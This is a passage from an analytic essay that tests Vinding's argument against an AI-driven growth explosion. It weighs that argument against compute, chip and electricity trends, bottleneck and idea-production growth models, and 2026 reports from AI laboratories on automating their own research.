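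3. At some point AI and robots will do these tasks as well as people.
4. AI and robots will not have the limits in the second premise.

If all four are true, a factory might take days to produce a worker as skilled as one who now takes twenty years to train. This would not require better transistors. The commenter thought a growth explosion would also need many new innovations, but saw no reason why hardware shouldn't multiply quickly.

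Vinding accepts the third premise. He objects that the first gives people too much importance, since machines are already better than people at many other tasks that growth depends on, from harvesting to making chips, yet growth has slowed. He also expects growth that relies on adding more equipment to become more expensive. Past efficiency gains made each new round of equipment cheaper and helped create the wealth to pay for it. With smaller gains, expansion costs more and the money available to invest grows more slowly.

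Vinding uses the example of industrial robots, whose number was growing by about 12 percent a year. If robots became the main workforce while innovation per robot declined, the economy would grow by no more than 12 percent a year. Vinding is right that this is a reason to doubt a growth explosion. But an economy growing at 12 percent doubles every six years, about four times as fast as today's. If growth came near that ceiling, Model 2's forecast would be wrong too.

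The commenter answered that a technology's past growth is misleading once it overtakes its rival. For example, the number of fusion plants built so far wouldn't predict how many people will build once fusion is the cheapest source of power. Suppose the current technology for some job improves by 5 percent a year and its use grows by 10 percent. A new technology starts out worse but improves by 20 percent a year. When it overtakes the old one, growth in use should rise from 10 percent a year to more than 20. Vinding replied that fusion plants produce only energy, while robots do many different jobs and overtake people at them one by one, so their numbers could keep rising at a familiar rate.

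The dispute depends on whether machines overtake people at many jobs at about the same time. Today's industrial robots mostly repeat a few movements, so their growth is a poor guide to that of robots that could learn almost any manual job. AI chips are a better example, because language models became useful for many things at once. Forecasts based on the chip industry's usual growth would have missed the increase that followed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

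However, the chip boom has a bottleneck of the kind Vinding describes. The podcast host Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says that the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only 20 percent a year. The cost of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, though old chips normally get cheaper. AI companies evidently want more hardware than the industry can make. Better chips can make up for some of the shortage. Switching factories from other products to AI chips can also help, but each factory can switch only once.

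### The forecast that AI would slow down

In March 2023, Vinding added an appendix to the post, which he last updated in September 2024. It predicted that AI's relative rate of progress would probably slow within a few years. He gave three reasons:

- **Cost.** Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser had calculated that if the largest models kept growing as they had since about 2012, the computing costs would exceed the whole output of the United States soon after 2026.
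- **Memory.** The computation behind large language models had been growing about 750-fold every two years, while memory capacity and bandwidth at most doubled.
- **Data.** Pablo Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to run out of high-quality text, probably before 2026.

Vinding was right that the earlier pace, a 750-fold rise every two years or about 27-fold a year, could not last. Training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, has grown about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, according to Epoch AI. He also put the chance of American or world output more than doubling by 2027 at less than 10 percent. World growth has stayed near 3 percent, so a doubling would require extraordinary growth in 2027. But few supporters of Model 1 had predicted a doubling so soon, which makes this a weak test of the two models.

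The further slowdown Vinding expected has not happened. In 2021, he wrote that the rapid growth of the largest training runs did not seem to have continued after 2018, and in the appendix he predicted that growth rates would keep falling. Training compute has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. Recent growth is less certain because companies disclose little. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed the training run for Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known.

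AI's abilities have also been improving faster. The research organisation METR measures how long a human professional takes to do the software tasks that AI completes half the time. Wiblin reports that this length doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024 and has doubled every four months since. A falling doubling time means a rising relative rate of progress, the opposite of what Vinding predicted. AI is strongest at software, so its other abilities may be improving more slowly, but Epoch AI's index of about 40 benchmarks from many fields also shows faster progress. The best score on the index rose by 6 points a year before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and has risen by 14 points a year since.

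Developers got around the data limit partly by having models attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, then training them on the successful attempts, which requires much less new human writing. Vinding had mentioned that AI might produce its own data, but did not expect this to be enough. The memory limit is harder to judge because engineers can compensate for slow memory by spreading a model over more chips. This may have been expensive, but training compute kept growing.

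According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train in 2025. That is tiny compared with American economic output. In 2021, Vinding took DeepMind's losses of more than a billion dollars over three years as a sign that the growth was unsustainable. Customers now pay for much of the training, and Wiblin reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year by May 2026.

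Still, these trends can't all continue for long, because they are growing at very different rates.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 times | Epoch AI |
| Cost of training | 3.5 times | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | Epoch AI |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.5 times | Epoch AI |
| Length of training runs | 1.4 times | Epoch AI |
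| Number of machines that print advanced chips | 1.2 times | Wiblin |

If a training run cost $500 million in 2025 and the cost kept rising 3.5-fold a year, it would exceed today's US GDP in about 2034. Lohn and Musser's limit is therefore real, but years further away than their calculation suggested.

Other limits may come sooner. Training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and Epoch AI expects the largest to reach that length around 2027. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute. The remaining two-thirds would still require about 3.6-fold growth a year, faster than the supply of new chips is growing. The leading companies can sustain that rate for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing power. Once they have most of it, they can sustain it only if the whole industry builds faster, and AI investment is already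 close to $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

Electricity is the limit closest to Vinding's original argument. The record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Pilz and colleagues calculated that if the growth they observed continued, the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts in 2030, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They expected power to become the main constraint, though companies could spread a training run over several sites.

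Spreading the work out does not reduce the total power it needs, however. The world's AI chips are equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, 翁 reports, citing Epoch AI. In 2025 the largest AI supercomputer used about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so all of them together would need very roughly 20 gigawatts. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so AI's share is still below 1 percent. If total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year while computing per watt improves 1.34-fold, as Pilz and colleagues found for leading systems, AI would need about 7 percent of today's electricity in four years and all of it in about eight. Well before then, either AI's growth would have to slow or electricity generation would have to grow far faster than it has in recent decades, an energy explosion that Vinding considers unlikely.

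## Whether growth with many bottlenecks could still explode

Shortages of chips and electricity are the kind of limit that Model 2 predicts. But an economy with many bottlenecks could still grow far faster than today's. The commenter who raised the demographic explanation for the slowdown began by objecting that growth might explode even if cognitive ability is a modest part of what it takes to achieve goals and one bottleneck among many, and even if machines overtake people without any sudden jump.

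Vinding replied that these assumptions do not rule out much higher growth but make an explosion a lot less likely, because removing any single bottleneck would not set one off. This argument works against an explosion that starts when one ability improves, but less well against one in which AI eases many bottlenecks together. The commenter had also relaxed Model 2's assumption about timing, supposing only that machines would surpass people smoothly, which could happen within twenty years.

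### One system or many

Each model combines a claim about whether a single system pulls ahead of everything else with a separate claim about whether growth explodes. All four combinations are possible.

| | Growth explodes | Growth stays gradual |
|---|---|---|
| One system pulls ahead | Model 1 | One AI outthinks everybody while the economy grows at 3 percent |
| Many systems develop together | Hanson, Drexler and the commenter | Model 2 |

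Kaj Sotala (2017), in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, found Vinding's book the most compelling case yet against a single AI that races ahead alone. An AI that depends on the rest of the economy does better by trading with it than by trying to do everything itself. But Sotala thought that a community of AIs might still take off together. If AIs thought a thousand times as fast as people, a job that seemed to take an hour when another AI did it would seem to take six weeks when a person did it, so the AIs would soon trade mostly with each other. Sotala cites a scenario by J Storrs Hall in which such a community grows from the equivalent of 30,000 people to 5 billion in ten years, doubling about every seven months.

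The speed advantage applies only to mental work, as Sotala admits, and the AIs might still have to order manufactured goods from people. A reader replied that slow manufacturing and transport could stretch the takeoff over several decades.

Vinding gives another reason for delay in his book. Much of what people know about running an economy, such as which handles to turn on an oil rig, is not written down, so machines would have to learn it by trial and error. Sotala answered that this kind of knowledge is mostly pattern recognition, which AI was quickly getting better at, and that firms would add sensors and reorganise their work to give AI the data it needs. DeepMind's software had already made Google's data centres 15 percent more power-efficient. But data centres are an easy case because they are already full of sensors. Rebuilding oil rigs and hospitals around AI would take much longer.

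### The loop from output to ideas

The commenter's explosion depends on AI restoring the feedback loop in which output pays for researchers, researchers find ideas, and ideas raise output.

Economists often describe the search for ideas with the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *L*^λ × *A*^φ

where *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones, and it is lower the faster ideas become harder to find.

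If the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate of technology is proportional to *A*^(λ + φ − 1). Growth therefore accelerates if λ + φ is above 1. When φ is below 1, this is equivalent to λ/(1 − φ) being above 1.

| λ | φ | λ/(1 − φ) | Growth rate after one doubling of *A* | After ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 15 percent higher | 4 times as high |
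| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 13 percent lower | A quarter as high |

Crossing the threshold does not make growth fast straight away. With a ratio of 1.33, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling took 20 years, almost 150 years would pass before a doubling took less than a year.

The equation also weakens one of Vinding's arguments. With a ratio of 1.33, the number of researchers doubles while the growth rate rises by only 15 percent, so each researcher adds 43 percent less to growth than before. Growth can therefore accelerate while innovation per person falls, as the commenter came to argue. Falling innovation per person prevents an explosion only if the number of researchers grows too slowly to make up for it.

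### What a bottleneck does to growth

The equation leaves out factories and power stations. A simple formula for output can include them:

*Y* = 1 / (*a*/*X* + (1 − *a*)/*Z*)

Here *X* is cognitive work, *Z* is everything else that production needs, and *a* is the weight of cognitive work. Let *X* and *Z* both start at 1, and let *a* be 0.5. If AI multiplies *X* by a thousand while *Z* stays the same, output almost doubles, but *Z* still limits it. Spread over ten years, this increase would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth. Within a single year, it would come close to a growth explosion. Either way, the increase happens only once, and even infinite cognitive work could not raise output above twice its starting level.

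The result changes greatly if AI can also multiply *Z*.

| Rise in *X* | Rise in *Z* | Rise in output | Annual growth if spread over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | None | 2 times | 7 percent |
| 1,000 times | 2 times | 4 times | 15 percent |
| 1,000 times | 10 times | 20 times | 35 percent |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 100 percent |

So Vinding and the commenter mainly disagree about how quickly AI and robots could multiply mines, factories and power stations. The weight *a* matters too. A supporter of Model 1 might set it at 0.9, and then a thousandfold rise in cognitive work alone would multiply output almost ten times. Thorstad makes the same point about self-improving software, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps become instant and the rest do not change, the algorithm runs only ten times faster.

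### How economists have combined the two

Aghion and colleagues published several models of AI and growth in 2019. In one, tasks that are hard to automate hold growth back, which fits recent decades fairly well. In others, automation or self-improving AI makes growth accelerate, and in some of these output becomes infinite at a finite date. Vinding calls such models trivially implausible in the limit. He also notes that Aghion and colleagues doubted their equations for an intelligence explosion, because of bottlenecks that AI might not resolve. He reads them as tentatively sceptical, which seems fair.

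A model that wrongly predicts infinite growth by some date can still describe the decades before it. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite in 2026. That prediction was obviously wrong, but the population did grow extremely fast, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975.

Vinding's reading of Davidson's 2021 report is also fair, though incomplete. Davidson gave about a 40 percent chance to a slowdown after which the economy would double only every fifty years or so, which agrees with Vinding's expectation that growth will keep slowing. But Davidson also gave a more than 10 percent chance to 30 percent annual growth, which anyone planning around Model 2 alone would find hard to ignore.

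Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, are the most favourable to an explosion. They add a second feedback loop to the one that runs through ideas, in which output also pays for more machines and AI workers. Suppose that doubling these inputs multiplies output by 2^β even without new ideas. Growth then accelerates if λ/(1 − φ) + β is above 1. From estimates of how much harder ideas have become to find, they calculate that β needs to be only about 0.68. Ideas would therefore contribute about 0.32, far too little to accelerate growth alone, and most of the acceleration would come from adding machines and AI workers.

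Economists usually expect β to be close to 1, because twice as many farms, factories and workers should produce about twice as much. Vinding's bottlenecks matter here because land and energy may be harder to double. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the question is when such limits take effect, and that sunlight alone provides more than enough energy for a temporary explosion in growth.

They are less certain about construction. China sustained growth of around 10 percent a year and briefly reached 15, so for the economy to grow at 30 percent, the stock of machines and buildings would have to grow about twice as fast as in China's best years. If everything except cognitive work grew at China's sustained rate for ten years while cognitive work rose a thousandfold, the bottleneck formula with *a* at 0.5 gives growth of about 18 percent a year. A decade of growth at that rate would contradict Model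 2's forecast but still fall far short of Model 1's.

Whether growth could explode also depends on the price of AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the computing for an AI as productive as a person would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that price, an economy that reinvested a fifth of its output could grow at 30 percent a year without any new ideas. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computation as they assumed, the economy could not grow that fast at 2023 prices. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robots.

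Their most useful reply to Vinding is about gradual automation. When AI takes over a task, people can move to the tasks that remain, which eases the next bottleneck. With bottlenecks as strong as in the formula above, and practically unlimited AI for automated tasks, output is multiplied by 1/*f*², where *f* is the share of tasks that still need people. Automating the first tenth of tasks raises output by only 23 percent, while going from 80 to 90 percent automated quadruples it. One would therefore expect ordinary growth early in such a process.

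However, the argument assumes that AI eventually automates the last tasks and that there are enough chips. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. Delay could also prevent an explosion, since even a ten-thousandfold rise in output is only about 12 percent a year if it takes eighty years. Erdil and Besiroglu judged each of the main objections unlikely to prevent 30 percent annual growth on its own, and gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by such growth this century. They also warn that forecasting such growth means applying growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

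### Could better software be the trigger?

The feedback loop also answers Vinding's question of why skills such as writing code should set off an explosion when calculation did not. An AI that can do AI research makes AI better at that research, whereas a faster calculator does not invent a better one. His doubt that better planning and code would speed up hardware enough is harder to answer.

But software might keep improving on existing chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) therefore separates three cases. The last column shows how far effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) could rise before reaching physical limits.

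| Type | What AI automates | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a model | 50 percent | 10¹² times |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | Many months to make new chips | 75 percent | 10¹⁸ times |
| Full-stack | All of this, plus building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 90 percent | 10²³ times |

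These are the chances that progress accelerates once AI has fully automated the work, leaving aside regulation and conflict, so they are not the chances that a growth explosion will happen. The estimate for software depends on how many times software progress doubles for each doubling of cognitive work. That figure is about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which puts the central estimate very close to the threshold for acceleration.

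A full-stack explosion is the type most likely to accelerate, but also the slowest to start and the most widely spread. It would involve mining, construction and energy in many countries, while a software explosion could concentrate power in one country or even one company. In one scenario that Forethought considers fairly plausible, software and chip design are not enough on their own, and progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, then accelerates until doublings take months or less. This starts out like Model 2 and ends like Model 1, so a gradual start would not rule out an explosion later.

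### Whether ideas about AI get harder too quickly

Thorstad objects that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. An AI may be better at finding ideas, but it would still face this problem. One of his examples is the chip industry, where research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and firms kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research.

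The same figures can support the other side. To offset an eighteenfold fall, firms had to increase their effort about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same period, so each doubling of effort yielded roughly five doublings of transistors, well above the threshold of one. Forethought reports a similar figure for computing power per dollar. A feedback loop can therefore accelerate even in a field where ideas are becoming much harder to find.

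This does not refute Thorstad, because the effort included expensive equipment as well as thinking, and chips are now closer to their physical limits. He also stresses that good returns at one time do not show that returns will stay good while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. But many AIs about as capable as good human researchers might be enough for a growth explosion, if they could also get the factories built. Thorstad sets aside weaker economic claims of this kind, which he considers contentious but worth serious consideration.

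### Does software research need more chips?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If nothing can replace that computing power, a million AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would spend most of their time waiting. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily research labour can replace computing power, using data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In their main model, labour replaces it easily, so software could keep improving on existing chips. When they allowed for the rising cost of experiments on the largest models, labour could hardly replace computing power. In that case, extra thinking alone would add even less than in the bottleneck formula, where it could double output.

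The two results come from the same firms, so we cannot settle the dispute from the data unless we know whether researchers need to test ideas at full scale. If small experiments are a good guide to large models, the first result is more relevant. Otherwise, Vinding's expectation that hardware will limit software looks right.

People might be a bottleneck in research too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that does more research per chip from AI that can do kinds of research that only people could do before. Efficiency is of limited use while some necessary task still requires a person, because the extra copies of the AI would have to wait for that task to be done. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so it can only show when AI could replace human researchers, not whether progress would then explode.

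Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the strength of the whole loop by asking whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of training compute stopped growing. In their model, it would if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimated a gain of around 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. By this estimate, the loop is too weak to sustain itself, but the gain has been rising.

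The estimate is rough, and engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them. Still, it is better evidence than world growth because it measures the loop directly. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could rapidly get better at AI research without improving much at other valuable work. This would be an intelligence explosion with little effect on the economy, at least at first.

### What the laboratories report

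Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave different accounts of their own research in the autumn of 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September, according to Infobae's "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September..." (October 2026).

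Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026). The company said an unusually good new model came from more computing power and organisational investment.

The two accounts can both be true, because Anthropic measured how much of the work AI does and Google DeepMind measured how fast the results improve. If the 26 percent of the work that Claude does had once taken 26 percent of the researchers' time and now took none, research would be only 35 percent faster. A bottleneck produces this combination of a large share of the work and a modest gain in speed. But the share grew from almost nothing in six months, and the gain in speed would rise steeply as the share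 approached 100 percent. Anthropic based the 26 percent estimate on its own models' ratings, which may be too generous.

In a later interview, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains ("Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases," The News International, November 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the October report unless the self-improvement loop became much stronger within weeks.

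### Institutions and dates

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends mostly on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Vinding could use the same example, but Kapoor and colleagues also ask how to make the trials faster, perhaps by replacing some tests with computer simulations. Part of *Z* consists of rules and habits, which a government can sometimes change sooner than anyone can build a power station. A bottleneck today is therefore weak evidence about growth in twenty years.

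They take seriously the idea that AI could automate AI research, but doubt that this is close. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap to close soon. He had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026) he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, but mathematical results are unusually easy to check, so Kapoor and colleagues could accept all of that progress and still doubt the forecast. AI research is a mixed case because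 a benchmark score is easy to check, but it can take months to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing.

Erdil, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on growth, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published as "AI researchers debate what we should do next" (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, which is still much sooner than the "many decades or even centuries" of Model 2. Neither date implies a growth rate, so someone could accept Erdil's later date and still expect growth to explode in the 2040s.
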